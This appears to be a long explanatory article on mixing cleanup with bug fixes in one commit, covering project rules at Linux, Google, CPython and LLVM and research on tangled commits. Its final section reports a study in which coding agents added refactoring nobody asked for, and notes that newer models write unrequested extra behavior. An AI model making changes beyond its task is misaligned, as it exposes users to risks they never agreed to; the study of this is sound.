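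Ferreira and colleagues give conflicting answers on whether refactoring is riskier when it shares a commit with other work. Their summary describes code from mixed commits as often prone to bugs, but their results section concludes that mixed refactoring is less bug-prone than pure refactoring. For both kinds, the median was 19 further changes before somebody reported a bug.

### Objections to cleaning up along the way

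Someone who asks for a bug fix hasn't agreed to the risk of a cleanup. Ferreira and colleagues describe a case from Spring Boot, a Java application framework. In October 2015, while adding a feature, a developer moved nine lines into a new method but didn't pass along the command-line arguments. Four months later, a user reported that their configuration file no longer loaded after an upgrade. The user had gained nothing from the tidier method. The same paper cites a survey at Microsoft in which 76% of developers said that refactoring risks introducing bugs.

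Fowler's answer is to work in small steps and test after each one. That works well for a rename in well-tested code, but it depends on the quality of the tests. In an honors thesis at the University of Texas, Rachatasumrit found that refactorings were involved in almost half of failed test cases. The refactorings didn't necessarily cause those failures, but the result suggests that developers should run the tests after a refactoring even when the edit looks harmless. Tests can only catch errors in the code they cover, and Spring Boot's evidently didn't cover those arguments.

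A second objection is that cleanup distracts people from the task. *An Empirical Study on Developer Related Factors Characterizing Fix-Inducing Commits* found that commits that later needed a fix were significantly less focused on one topic than other commits. The study doesn't show that lost focus caused the faults, because difficult work can produce both scattered commits and bugs. Fowler's two hats and his advice to note problems for later deal with the distraction fairly well, though they require some discipline. Some people also object that refactoring takes time from features, and he replies that its whole purpose is to deliver features faster. That reply works only for cleanups that reach the break-even point, as he accepts when he tells programmers not to refactor for looks alone.

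The most serious objection is that developers may clean up code without knowing its purpose. Di Penta and colleagues found an example in Hive, a tool for querying large datasets. A developer changed a variable from an old timestamp type to its newer version, which must have looked like an improvement. A later bug fix changed it back, with a comment that the old type was necessary for compatibility with earlier versions. At Meta, Mockus and colleagues list two similar dangers in removing dead code: engineers may need it in an emergency, or a colleague may still be writing it.

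Fowler's comprehension refactoring partly answers this objection, because it starts with working out what the code does. Mockus and colleagues add that reworking code whose authors have left helps the current team learn how it operates. Both are reasons to study unfamiliar code rather than avoid it. But they apply to someone who has taken the time to understand the code, and a developer who is only there to fix a bug often hasn't. The Hive developer could have understood what the old type did and still not known who depended on it.

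Martin's rule is still easy to follow safely when a developer can't tell why `refund_total` has its own discount code, because they can leave that code alone and rename `tax` instead.

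## Where do software projects disagree about cleanup?

Whether anyone would merge that new name depends on the project. Several large projects have written rules about cleanup. They mostly agree that it should be separate from other work, but disagree about how separate and whether they want it at all.

The table below compares six sets of rules. Two are from the Linux kernel: its general advice to contributors and its documentation page *Networking subsystem (netdev)*, which covers network code. The other four are from Google, whose guide describes its own practice; Chromium, the open-source project behind the Chrome browser; CPython, the standard implementation of Python, whose rules are in the Python Developer's Guide's *Lifecycle of a pull request*; and LLVM, a collection of tools for building compilers.

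| Project | Do maintainers want cleanup? | Separate commit? | Separate pull request? | What may share a commit with a fix? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linux kernel, general advice | Not covered | Yes | No | No other type of change |
| Linux kernel, networking | Simple cleanup only as part of other work, except spelling and grammar fixes | Yes | No | No other type of change |
| Google | Yes, by implication | Usually | Usually | Small cleanups, such as a better local variable name |
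| Chromium | Yes, by implication | Yes | Yes | No exception given |
| CPython | Documentation typos, yes; formatting alone, usually not | Yes, for unrelated code | Yes, for unrelated changes | By implication, cosmetic changes to the code being fixed |
| LLVM | Yes, but formatting only in code the author is about to change | Yes | If a reviewer asks | Formatting of the changed lines, if the real change stays visible |

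Google and Chromium have the same answer in both middle columns because a CL normally enters the history as one commit.

### How separate is separate?

Linux kernel developers post all but the simplest work as a series of patches. According to the kernel documentation, it should be possible to describe each patch in one line, whether it adds a field to a data structure or a whole new driver. The documentation also warns against overdoing this, citing a developer who posted 500 patches for a single file. A cleanup needs its own patch, but that patch can be in the same series as the work it accompanies.

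At Google, putting a refactoring in its own changelist (CL) usually means a second review. A developer who wants to repair a bug in a class and also give the class a new name and location would send the repair as one CL and the rest as another. Small cleanups can stay in the same CL, and the author and reviewer decide together when a refactoring is large enough to make the CL harder to review. Reviewers may also reject a CL for size alone. About 100 lines is usually fine, and 1,000 is usually too many.

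Chromium words the rule more strictly. A CL should make only one type of change, so refactoring and a change in behavior need separate CLs. The split lets a reviewer check quickly that a refactoring only moves code, and it lets someone revert the new behavior without losing the refactoring. Chromium doesn't mention an exception for variable names, but it presents this guidance as tips rather than formal policy, so its reviewers may be no stricter in practice than Google's.

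Beck proposes separating structural and behavioral changes as a week-long experiment, in which each pull request contains only one kind and is labeled accordingly. He separates them because structural changes are usually reversible and behavioral ones are not. A developer who dislikes the name `subtotal` can change it back, but reverting a faulty tax calculation doesn't recall invoices customers have already received.

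Beck expects pull requests to get smaller and reviewers to approve the structural ones quickly. He also expects developers to sometimes mix structural and behavioral changes, then have to separate them or rewrite the code. These are predictions, and he asks readers to report what happens.

Beck's limit differs from the single-purpose norm. A pull request that restored the missing invoice item and corrected the rounding would meet his limit, since both edits change behavior, but it has two purposes. A kernel series with one cleanup patch and one feature patch has a single purpose per patch, but as one pull request it would break his limit because it mixes cleanup with a behavior change.

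Developers can also clean up before they start a feature. In kau.sh's *Campground PR*, a team lead describes having developers look through the code that the feature will affect, tidy it and submit the result as its own pull request. The team then has a better idea of how long the feature will take, and reviewers don't have to separate the feature from the refactoring. This follows Martin's boy scout rule, though it delays the feature by one review.

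LLVM's developers have disagreed about how much separation to require. In February 2025 one of them revised the contributor guide after a reviewer asked for formatting changes to be moved to a new pull request, which seemed to contradict the guide. LLVM now recommends a separate commit within the same pull request when formatting might obscure the real change, and warns that reviewers may ask for a separate pull request that merges first. The message with that revision, *Explain how to handle excessive formatting changes*, adds that some LLVM projects don't want the formatting changes at all.

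### The kernel's networking rules

The networking maintainers had been turning away simple cleanups for some time before anyone wrote the policy down. In October 2024 one of them, Horman (2024), proposed a paragraph about it in *docs: netdev: document guidance on cleanup patches*. He thought the policy was probably documented already but couldn't find it. He called the topic subjective and acknowledged that the maintainers discouraged a wider range of patches than his text described.

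His first draft gave the examples of fixing warnings from `checkpatch.pl`, a script that checks kernel code for style problems, and reordering variable declarations. Networking code declares local variables from the longest line to the shortest, and some contributors were sending patches that only put old declarations in that order.

Kicinski (2024), a fellow maintainer, suggested that the section mention bulk conversions to "managed" functions, which release a device's resources automatically. He wrote that people like to post these conversions but that they bring very little benefit. He also suggested a note that spelling fixes are fine. Horman included both suggestions, and the new section entered the Linux kernel documentation on October 10, 2024.

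The section discourages simple cleanups "which are not in the context of other work" because the maintainers feel that the burden of churn, meaning many small edits to existing code, outweighs the value of such cleanups. This is a judgment from experience, and they give no figures for the burden or the value.

In August 2025, *docs: netdev: refine the clean-up patch examples* (Kicinski, 2025) broadened the first clean-up example in the netdev documentation to cover "other trivial coding style warnings" as well as those from `checkpatch.pl`. Other checking tools were prompting similarly low-value patches. Kicinski considers the warnings useful for new code, but fixing them in existing code "a waste of review time". The broader wording was still in place in September 2026.

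None of this stops a developer from cleaning up code they are working on. The kernel's general rule still applies, so the cleanup gets its own patch, inside a series whose main work justifies it. If the invoice program followed the networking rules, a series might look like this:

```
[PATCH 1/3] Rename tax to subtotal in invoice_total
[PATCH 2/3] Print the subtotal on each invoice
[PATCH 3/3] Test the printed subtotal
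```

The first patch makes the second easier to read. If the developer posted the first patch alone, it would probably count as a simple cleanup that the maintainers discourage.

Cleanup that accompanies a bug fix is harder to place. The networking maintainers keep two versions of the code, `net` for fixes and `net-next` for work intended for a future release. If a developer fixing a bug in `net` also wants to give a variable a better name, the rename doesn't clearly belong in `net`, and sending it to `net-next` by itself would separate it from the fix that justified it. The rules don't address this case directly, so the developer may have to wait until they next add a feature to the same code.

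Cleanup patches also count toward limits on how many patches a developer should submit. Developers should avoid posting more than 15 patches in a series or having more than 15 under review for either version at once. Reviewers put off a long series until they have a large block of time, but they can review a short one immediately.

The networking maintainers want old code to reach the current style eventually, so they ask developers who add lines to an old file to follow the latest guidelines, even if the surrounding code doesn't. LLVM instead asks developers to match the style already in the file so that it stays uniform. Neither project wants patches that reformat old code in bulk.

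Unlike Google's guidance, the Linux kernel documentation discourages mixing code and tests in one networking commit. It still calls for both in the same patch series, so the reviewer receives them together.

### Cleaning only where someone is already working

CPython contributors may not put cosmetic changes to unrelated code in the same commit as a fix or feature, and the Python Developer's Guide warns that maintainers usually reject pull requests that contain only formatting changes. Reformatting the whole billing file in the same commit as the invoice repair would break the first rule, and maintainers would probably reject a separate pull request for the reformatting. They welcome small fixes to typos in documentation, but they close pull requests that only update the year in a copyright notice.

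The word "unrelated" leaves some room to tidy code that a fix already changes. Murray (2018), replying to a proposed cleanup, explained that such a change is more likely to introduce a bug than a worthwhile benefit unless the existing code is causing somebody a problem. CPython's developers make these changes when they are already modifying the code for another reason, because they might be introducing bugs anyway.

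This is a reasonable way to limit risk, but it makes faults harder to trace. Separate commits help only during review, because CPython squashes each pull request when merging it. Araujo (2013), in *mention issues with code churn in the devguide*, noted "two contrary kinds of advice". Some people told contributors to clean up code while changing it for a fix or feature, and others told them to put separate concerns in separate commits.

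Ruby on Rails, a web application framework, generally doesn't accept cosmetic changes that add nothing substantial to its stability, functionality or testability. The project would probably reject a rename sent alone, but it might accept a refactoring that made the discount calculation easier to test.

LLVM's developers want the whole codebase to follow their naming convention eventually, but they explicitly reject large-scale reformatting as a way to get there. They consider it reasonable to rename a class's methods when the author is about to change that class in some other way, and they ask for the renaming in a separate commit. Formatting changes should ideally come before the functional change, and the commit message for the formatting should include the label NFC so that reviewers know the author didn't intend to change what the program does.

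Some LLVM contributors are more enthusiastic about cleanup. In *Submitting simple NFC patches*, Chris encourages people to improve LLVM as a whole and not just "stay in your lane". He writes that someone making the same mechanical edit throughout the codebase should get approval from somebody, but doesn't need it from everyone whose code the edit touches. He asks for more care with edits that only look mechanical. For example, replacing one type of lookup table with another everywhere could break code that relies on how the old type behaves.

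The networking maintainers, Murray and LLVM's coding standards all favor cleanup by people who already have another reason to change the code. This is close to the boy scout rule, since Martin asks programmers to improve modules they are checking in anyway. People who arrive only to clean are the most likely to have their patches rejected. Martin's followers would still disagree with the kernel and LLVM projects about how to submit cleanup, because both projects want even a welcome cleanup in its own commit.

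### Why the rules differ

Some of these projects explain their rules, and others leave readers to infer the reasons. Reviewers' workload, support for old releases, testing and trust among contributors probably all influence the rules, but their effects are hard to separate because a project like CPython has volunteer reviewers, several supported releases and many contributors who don't know each other.

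Review time is the reason maintainers give most plainly for objecting to cleanup. CPython employs nobody to review pull requests, and the Python Developer's Guide describes the lack of reviews as a bottleneck. When Raymond Hettinger (2019) objected to a set of minor cleanups, he pointed out that reviewers could have spent the time on known bugs, requested features or documentation.

At a company, the same employer pays the author and the reviewer and benefits if later work goes faster. A volunteer project doesn't pay for the author's time, but its reviewers' time is scarce. Suppose its reviewers have a total of 20 hours a week, and a cleanup takes 10 minutes to review while a bug fix takes 40. Reviewing 30 cleanups in a week would take five of those hours, enough time to review seven bug fixes. Each cleanup could pass the earlier break-even test and still be a poor use of the reviewers' time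 that week.

Automated review hasn't removed the shortage of reviewers. Two services now use AI models to review Linux networking patches, and patch authors have to answer the AI comments as they would a person's. The Linux kernel documentation warns that a large patch series that gets a lot of AI feedback will probably get little attention from human reviewers.

Cleanup can make extra work for the maintainers of older releases, which the person cleaning up may never see. *When it comes to git history, less is more* (2021) explains that in a project that backports fixes, each commit that doesn't apply cleanly to the older code takes much more labor. If a cleanup rewrites a few lines in a project that supports five older releases, and developers later fix three bugs on those lines, maintainers could face up to 15 conflicts. A company that runs only the latest version of its web service would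 avoid these conflicts because it has no older releases to fix.

Reformatting also makes merging harder for anyone who maintains a modified copy of the code, which is partly why LLVM warns against needlessly reformatting one type of file.

Concern about older releases now extends to some bug fixes. In 2026 Kicinski proposed sending certain minor fixes to `net-next`, without the `Fixes:` tag that guides backporting. The proposal covers bugs that meet all of these conditions:

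- The bug is in a hardware driver.
- It involves missing or faulty error handling.
- An AI tool or other code analyzer found it.
- People have seen it happen only after altering the kernel or deliberately causing a failure.

He wrote that the first wave of AI-generated fixes had mostly concerned code the maintainers care about, but that irrelevant driver fixes were slowly increasing. As of September 2026, the rules didn't include his proposal.

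Good tests make cleanup safer, which may be one reason Google can leave small cases to the author and reviewer. Google expects tests to cover even a pure refactoring. LLVM runs many of its tests after merging, on machines that volunteers provide, and its developers routinely revert broken commits, so a bad cleanup is a nuisance that somebody can quickly undo. Network drivers are harder to test because they control physical devices, and a reviewer may not own the right one, which is a good reason to be wary of converting dozens of drivers to managed functions in bulk.

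Differences in testing don't fully explain why projects disagree about cleanup. CPython requires its entire test suite to pass, yet its maintainers still usually reject formatting changes, which rarely break anything. They are presumably more concerned about review time and the history of the code.

Trust matters most when the cleanup requires judgment. In June 2018 a contributor, Demeyer, asked whether CPython had a policy against refactoring, after meeting resistance to a pull request that only moved code. Pitrou (2018) replied in *Policy on refactoring/clean up* that refactorings are generally fine if they make the code substantially easier to read or maintain. Guido van Rossum, Python's creator, was more suspicious. He thought that people who want to refactor a lot of code are often newcomers trying to make the code fit their understanding, when they should be changing their understanding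 to fit the code. Demeyer (2018) answered that the code might be the way it is only for historical reasons.

Either of them could be right about a particular function, and a newcomer would struggle to tell which. Hettinger prefers what van Rossum calls "holistic refactoring", which means cleaning up with the whole module and its users in mind. This is almost the reverse of Martin's advice to make one small improvement per visit. It requires more understanding before the first edit and probably leads to fewer, larger cleanups.

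Colleagues can settle such questions by asking each other, and they will usually still be there if the cleanup goes wrong. LLVM gives some of its contributors similar freedom. A contributor with three merged pull requests and the support of two existing contributors can apply for permission to commit directly. They may then make changes they consider obvious, including minor cleanups, without prior approval. LLVM can withdraw the permission from anyone who abuses it.

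## How often do people mix purposes in one commit, and what does it cost?

Researchers estimate how often people mix purposes by reading old commits and judging how many purposes each one served. Their estimates of the share that are tangled, meaning they serve more than one purpose, range from about 11% to 40%. There is less evidence on the effects of tangling, and the most careful experiment on code review had only 28 participants.

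### What researchers found in old commits

In *The Impact of Tangled Code Changes* (2013), Herzig and Zeller examined more than 7,000 commits from five open-source Java projects, each linked to a resolved bug report, feature request or similar issue. They classed a commit as tangled if it dealt with more than one issue or clearly included extra work, which was mostly cleanup and refactoring. Between 7% and 20% of bug-fixing commits were tangled, depending on the project.

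These are minimum figures, because Herzig and Zeller classified a commit only when they had no doubt, and as outsiders to the projects they usually had some. Of 3,047 bug-fixing commits, they judged 298 tangled and 251 single-purpose, and left 2,498 undecided. The true share of tangled commits could therefore be anywhere from 10% to 92%. The share among the commits they classified, 54%, is a poor estimate because a message listing two bug numbers is enough to identify a tangled commit, while showing that a commit contains nothing extra takes much more knowledge of the code. In the smallest project, Jaxen, they classified all 31 bug fixes and found five (16%) tangled.

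Most tangled commits combine only a few purposes. In the same study, 73% of them combined two tasks. *Detecting Multiple Semantic Concerns in Tangled Code Commits* (Koh, Walkinshaw and Shin, 2026) cites earlier research in which more than 90% had three purposes or fewer.

Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2020), in *A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits*, looked inside the commits. They recruited 64 people to label every changed line in 3,498 bug-fixing commits from 28 Java projects, almost 290,000 lines in all. Four people labeled each commit, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. The second column of figures covers only production code, which leaves out tests and examples:

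| What the line did | All changed lines | Production code only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed the bug | 25.1% | 49.2% |
| Changed a test | 39.6% | 0.0% |
| Changed documentation or comments | 14.0% | 21.7% |
| Changed only whitespace | 4.1% | 7.4% |
| Refactored code | 1.8% | 3.7% |
| Made an unrelated improvement | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Fewer than three people agreed | 14.9% | 17.4% |

Only a quarter of the changed lines fixed the bug. The largest group of other lines changed tests, which Google and most other projects want in the same commit as the fix. Herbold and colleagues call this mixing benign. Clear-cut refactoring of production code appeared in 7.8% of the commits and unrelated improvements in 2.9%. Whitespace changes appeared in 46.9%, so the share of commits that mix purposes depends heavily on whether whitespace changes count as a second purpose.

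In *How We Refactor, and How We Know It*, Murphy-Hill, Parnin and Black (2009) drew on records from more than 13,000 developers and 3,400 commits. They confirmed that programmers frequently mix refactoring with other changes, much as Fowler advises. They also found that programmers frequently don't mention the refactoring in their commit messages, so researchers who rely on messages to identify tangled commits will miss some of them.

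### Why the estimates disagree

The range of 11% to 40% comes from Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *ATOMIZER*, who cite five earlier studies for it. Herbold and colleagues compare several studies in more detail, including one by Tao and Kim and others by teams under Nguyen, Kochhar and Mills. The studies counted quite different things:

| Study | What the researchers counted | Tangled share |
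| --- | --- | --- |
| Herzig and Zeller | Bug-fixing commits in five projects | At least 7% to 20% |
| Tao and Kim | 453 commits in four projects | 17% |
| Nguyen and others | 1,296 bug-fixing commits | 23% |
| Kochhar and others | 498 changes to files, in fixes for 100 bugs | 28% |
| Mills and others | 2,311 changes to files, in fixes for 803 bugs | 32% to 50% |

The measured rate of tangling depends on whether a study counts commits or file changes. Suppose a developer makes ten commits that change five files each. If two of the commits each include three unrelated files, 20% of the commits are tangled but only 12% of the file changes are. If every commit includes one unrelated file, all the commits are tangled but only 20% of the file changes are. Converting one figure into the other requires the details of each commit.

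Definitions matter at least as much. If the invoice developer deletes `- 1` and adds a test for the last item, Herzig and Zeller would probably call that commit single-purpose, but Mills and his team would count the test file as a tangled change. They also counted every file change that only added code as tangled. Some of those additions may have been the fix, so their figure is a range.

Herbold and colleagues tried several definitions of "tangled" on the same commits. Under a definition close to Herzig and Zeller's, between 12% and 35% of the bugs had a tangled fix. Under the definition Mills used, between 39% and 48% of changes to Java files were tangled. Differences in definition alone could explain most of the disagreement between studies.

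People also disagree about individual lines. In production code, the labelers failed to agree on 14.3% of lines that at least one of them considered part of the fix. Herbold and colleagues estimate that people mislabeled about 9% of production lines by accident, which by their formula would leave only about 4% of lines without agreement. The remaining disagreements are probably real differences of opinion, mainly over whether a line was part of the fix, a refactoring or an unrelated improvement. This distinction was also hard to automate. A tool for detecting refactorings marked 23,682 lines in advance, and the labelers decided that more than a fifth of them were part of the bug fix.

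In *Untangling Fine-Grained Code Changes*, Dias, Bacchelli and colleagues (2015) argue that only the developer making a commit can separate its purposes properly, and only at the time of committing. They asked seven developers to sort their own changes by purpose for four months, but kept the data from only two. They had enough data to train a tool that suggests how to split a commit, but two developers are far too few to show how often developers in general mix purposes in one commit.

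Running tests is a way to estimate how much of a bug fix was necessary without relying on opinions. *The impact of tangled code changes on defect prediction models* (Herzig, Just and Zeller, 2015) describes work by Dallmeier, who reduced bug fixes in two projects to a set of changes that was enough to make the tests pass. On average, he needed only half of the changed statements, which Herzig and colleagues take as a sign that the fixes were tangled. But as Goel and colleagues found, tests alone can make necessary code look unneeded, as in the invoice example. Some of the statements Dallmeier left out may well have mattered in cases his tests didn't cover.

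Almost all these studies cover bug fixes in open-source Java projects. They use bug fixes because an outsider can compare the commit with the bug report. In those projects, at least one bug fix in ten probably has a distinct second purpose. The rate could be higher or lower for commits that add features and for commits inside companies.

### Why people tangle their commits

Herzig and colleagues read thousands of commits and talked to engineers, and they suggest two main reasons for mixing purposes in one commit. Sometimes nobody can separate the changes. An engineer who fixes a bug by rewriting a whole function may also complete a requested improvement, and no part of the rewrite belongs to only one of those. In other cases the engineer could separate the changes but gains nothing by doing so, because employers reward people for shipping features and fixing serious bugs, and seldom for a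 tidy commit history.

Splitting a commit afterward can also be awkward. Git lets a developer choose which changed lines to commit first, but it keeps only the latest version of each line. Suppose the invoice developer renames `tax` on the function's last line, then edits the same line to call a new version of `sales_tax`. To commit the rename separately, the developer has to retype a version of the line that no longer exists. Dias and colleagues point out that the alternative, committing after every small step, interrupts the work.

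Herzig and Zeller write that tangled changes make sense to developers and "should not be forbidden". They give the example of a misleading method name that caused a bug, and argue that renaming the method is part of the fix. By the same reasoning, the invoice developer could rename `tax` in the repair if somebody had introduced the bug by misreading that name. The kernel's rules would still require two patches.

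In the 2015 paper, Herzig and colleagues go further and say that tangled changes don't cause serious trouble in development, only in research that relies on commit histories. They give no evidence for the claim about development, and the kernel's maintainers, who bisect and backport constantly, would disagree with it.

### Do reviewers do better with separate changes?

The most direct evidence comes from *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2019), an experiment in which 12 professional developers, 6 PhD students and 10 master's students reviewed changes to a small Java arcade game. One change gave an enemy new behavior. The other was a refactoring that moved a method's logic from the individual enemy classes into a class they shared. Together the changes covered about 100 lines in seven files, and the researchers had planted three bugs in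 them.

The researchers divided the participants at random, after balancing the groups for experience and knowledge of the game. Fourteen people received all the edits in one pull request with a single commit. The other fourteen received the same edits split into two pull requests, one for each purpose. Before reviewing, everyone added three small features to the game so that the code wouldn't be completely unfamiliar.

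| Outcome | One tangled pull request | Two separate pull requests | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planted bugs found, out of 42 | 20 | 17 | 0.6 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 | 0.4 |
| Median review time | 13 min 51 s | 12 min 39 s | 0.66 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if splitting had no effect. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the groups differed significantly only in false alarms, which were comments reporting a problem that didn't exist. For example, one reviewer of the tangled version objected that only one class used a certain method, when other enemy classes used it too. Both groups understood the purpose of the changes equally well.

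The figures published by di Biase and colleagues imply that six of the fourteen reviewers who saw the tangled version raised a false alarm, compared with one of the fourteen who saw the separate versions. They report an effect size (Cliff's delta) of 0.36, which they class as medium. This measure compares every reviewer in one group with every reviewer in the other. The reviewer of the tangled version raised more false alarms in about 40% of these pairs and fewer in about 4%, a difference of 0.36.

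Splitting a pull request may well reduce false alarms, but this experiment is weak evidence for it. If one fewer reviewer of the tangled version had raised a false alarm, the p-value would have been about 0.07. Fisher's exact test, which suits small numbers better, gives about 0.08 with the actual counts. The researchers also ran several comparisons and chose not to adjust for the higher chance that one would look significant by luck.

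The experiment is equally weak evidence that splitting doesn't help reviewers find bugs. The average reviewer found 1.4 bugs in the tangled version and 1.2 in the separate ones. With 14 people in each group, the data are compatible with splitting leading each reviewer to find anywhere from 0.8 fewer bugs to 0.4 more. For the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference, it had to be about 0.8 bugs, more than half of what the average reviewer found. For review time, it had to be about seven minutes, in a review that averaged 14. The experiment would probably have missed a saving of two or three minutes, which would be welcome to someone who reviews code every day.

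The researchers also watched recordings of everyone's screen. Reviewers with separate pull requests more often opened other files to see how the program used the changed code. Reviewers of the tangled version more often went straight from working out the purpose of a change to judging whether it was correct. They found eight of their bugs this way, but also raised three of their six false alarms. Opening another enemy class would have prevented the mistaken complaint about the method, so it is plausible that checking less context led to false alarms. But this explanation depends on one researcher's notes on the recordings, and the paper reports no statistical test of it.

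The second group also made more suggestions, which could be another sign of more careful reading. Di Biase and colleagues list this difference among their conclusions, but the p-value is 0.4, so it could easily be chance, with a few talkative reviewers enough to produce it.

Using two pull requests also had a small drawback. Reviewers had to close one and get oriented in the other, and those who found a second bug typically took longer to reach it, a median of 375 seconds after the first compared with 222 for the tangled version. Only six people in each group found a second bug. Participants liked separation, and one who reviewed the tangled version commented, "Please make different commit for these two features."

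An earlier study gave more encouraging results. According to di Biase and colleagues, Tao and Kim (2015) built a tool that splits tangled changes and, in a preliminary evaluation, asked students to do review tasks with and without it. The students did better on the separated changes in about the same time. Di Biase and colleagues also cite a 2015 study by Barnett and others, which found that reviewers understood changes better when a tool had divided them, though di Biase and colleagues didn't find this in their own experiment.

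All these changes were small. A reviewer can easily keep 100 lines in mind, even if the lines serve two purposes. Di Biase and colleagues suggest that tangling might do more harm in larger changes, or to someone who reviews many changes in a day. That seems likely, and reviewers complain most in those situations, but the experiment didn't cover them.

### Small changes and merge times

A much larger study appears to be evidence against splitting. *Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?* (Kudrjavets, Nagappan and Rastogi, 2022) compared the number of changed lines with the time from opening to merging for 845,316 merged pull requests. These came from 100 popular GitHub projects, ten for each of ten programming languages. The paper concludes that size and merge time aren't related, and that developers can't speed up their work by making pull requests smaller.

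The data support the milder statement that larger pull requests have a weak tendency to take longer to merge. After excluding pull requests with no text changes and those merged instantly, the researchers found a rank correlation of 0.26, on a scale where 0 means no such tendency and 1 means that every larger pull request takes longer. Squaring the correlation suggests that size accounts for about 7% of the variation in rank. The result was much the same for every language and every day of the week. It was also similar for 401,790 reviews on two other platforms, where the correlations with merge time ran from 0.13 to 0.30.

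Time to merge includes a lot of waiting, and a slow test run or a maintainer in another time zone can hide almost any benefit to the reviewer. Half of the pull requests took more than about 17 hours to merge, while the reviewers in di Biase's experiment needed about 14 minutes. The settings are very different, but if reading typically takes minutes and waiting takes hours, halving the reading time would save the reviewer time but hardly change the time to merge.

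The study also says little about single-purpose commits, because it measured size. Consider two pull requests for the invoice program:

- One renames `sales_tax` throughout the codebase. It changes 200 lines in 60 files and has one purpose.
- The other deletes `- 1` and renames `tax` to `subtotal`. It changes four lines in one function and has two purposes.

The second pull request is much smaller, so a team with a 100-line limit would accept it even though it is tangled, and would reject the single-purpose one. Tangling tends to make changes larger, but most large changes have other causes. In a random sample of 100 unusually large pull requests, Kudrjavets and colleagues found that 31 added new code, 25 were major refactorings and 12 copied work to another release.

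The researchers compared different pull requests by different people and didn't observe anyone splitting one. Size isn't the only thing that can affect the wait, since a ten-line change to a login system may take longer to merge than 500 lines of new documentation. To learn how splitting affects merge times, somebody would have to submit the same work both whole and split, as di Biase and colleagues did for review. The merge-time study still gives reason to doubt promises that smaller pull requests will get merged sooner.

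### What tangling does to fault prediction

The best-measured harm from tangling is to people who use a project's history as data. Some companies and researchers try to predict which files are most likely to contain bugs, so that testers can concentrate on them. A common method is to count how many past bug fixes changed each file. If the invoice developer had reformatted three other files in the same commit as the repair, all four files would be counted as having had a bug, when only one did.

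To measure the distortion, Herzig and Zeller wrote a program to separate tangled commits. For each pair of edits, it estimates how closely they are related, from clues such as these:

- how far apart they are in the file
- whether they read or write the same variables
- whether developers have often changed the two files together in the past

The program starts with every edit in its own group and keeps merging the two most closely related groups until there is one group per purpose. The researchers told it how many purposes there were. They tested it on single-purpose commits that they had combined themselves, so they knew which edits belonged together. The program put about 80% of edits in the right group when a commit combined two purposes, and 58% when it combined four.

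The researchers then ran the program on the real commits they had classed as tangled. On average, at least 16.6% of source files had the wrong bug count. Between 6% and 50% of the files that had ranked among the most fault-prone no longer did, depending on the project and the cutoff the researchers used. They separated only the commits they were sure were tangled, so the full distortion could be larger. But the program makes mistakes, so some of the corrected counts will also be wrong.

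Herzig and colleagues then tested whether the errors affect predictions. Separating the commits made no significant difference to models that only predict whether a file has any bugs. A file recorded as having four bugs instead of three still counts as having bugs, and only 1.5% to 7.1% of the files with recorded bugs lost all of them after the separation. Models that predict the number of bugs became 5% to 200% more accurate, with a median improvement of 16.4%.

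That improvement is hard to interpret because the researchers used the separated data both to train the models and to check their predictions. The bug counts they treated as correct therefore changed along with the models. The new counts could be closer to the truth, or they could just be easier to predict. Testing both sets of models against hand-verified bug counts would have been more convincing.

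How much tangling matters for research depends on the question. Herbold and colleagues estimate that it affects 9% to 23% of bugs when the goal is to locate faulty files, and 8% to 47% when the goal is to build a fault-prediction model. The ranges are wide because their labelers couldn't agree on some lines. Tangling also affects the studies of refactoring and bugs described earlier. When Di Penta and colleagues reviewed refactorings suspected of causing faults, they struggled with 95 of the 384 cases because the commits were tangled.

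Damage to fault-prediction data has almost no effect on a team that doesn't use fault prediction, so for most developers it is a weak reason to spend time splitting commits.

### Benefits that nobody has measured

The main practical arguments for single-purpose commits are that they are easier to revert, bisect and backport, but none of these studies measured those benefits. Dias and colleagues cite earlier work on the harm tangling does to reviewing, reverting and integrating changes, but their own experiments test how well a tool can split commits. Zhu and colleagues describe a commit from the software project Pulumi that combined bug fixes, new features and support updates in 24 files and 131 hunks. They rightly warn that reverting a feature from such a commit could bring back a security hole, but they don't report that this happened.

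These arguments still hold, because they follow from how Git works, but they don't show how often the problem comes up. The studies of frequency suggest that it's rarer than an example can make it seem. The earlier calculation of lost work assumed that every commit contained five changes, and the team lost 56 sound changes in 100 commits. If instead 15 of the 100 commits were tangled, with two changes each and the same 3% chance that any change is faulty, the team would lose about one sound change by reverting the faulty commits. If half of all commits were tangled, it would lose about three.

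For an ordinary team, reverting a typical two-purpose commit is probably a minor nuisance. Such a commit probably adds little work to bisection either, since a developer who ends up there needs only one more test to find which change caused the bug, provided each change works without the other. The problems grow quickly with the number of purposes in a commit and the number of people who depend on the history. The kernel's maintainers support several old releases at once, and they insist on separate patches because they have years of experience with mixed ones. A five-person team with one version of its product has much less to gain from separating changes, and no study so far has measured how much.

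## Do coding agents mix cleanup into the changes they are asked for?

In the most direct comparison so far, coding agents mixed refactoring into other work less often than people did. That comparison used models from 2024 and early 2025. Newer models still write code that the task didn't need, but most of it seems to be extra behavior, such as checks for unusual inputs, rather than cleanup.

### Refactoring nobody asked for

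Tian and colleagues started with 128 issues from Java projects and read each one to confirm that it was a bug report or a request for a feature or improvement, not mainly a request for refactoring. Each issue had a developer's patch and up to 36 agent patches, one for each combination of 12 models and three agent frameworks (the software that lets a model read files and run commands). After discarding empty and unusable patches, the researchers had 3,691 agent patches. They ran RefactoringMiner, a tool that detects refactorings in Java code, on every patch.

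| Author of the patches | Patches | Share with refactoring | Refactorings per patch | Kinds of refactoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developers | 128 | 36.72% | 1.75 | 46 |
| All agents | 3,691 | 21.43% | 0.66 | 73 |
| Agents using SWE-agent | 1,435 | 25.85% | 1.19 | 73 |
| Agents using Agentless | 1,207 | 22.04% | 0.38 | 35 |
| Agents using OpenHands | 1,049 | 14.68% | 0.26 | 36 |

Every framework and all 12 models included refactoring in their patches less often than the developers did, with the models' rates ranging from 11% to 29%. But 393 of the 791 agent patches with refactoring were for issues that the developer had resolved without any.

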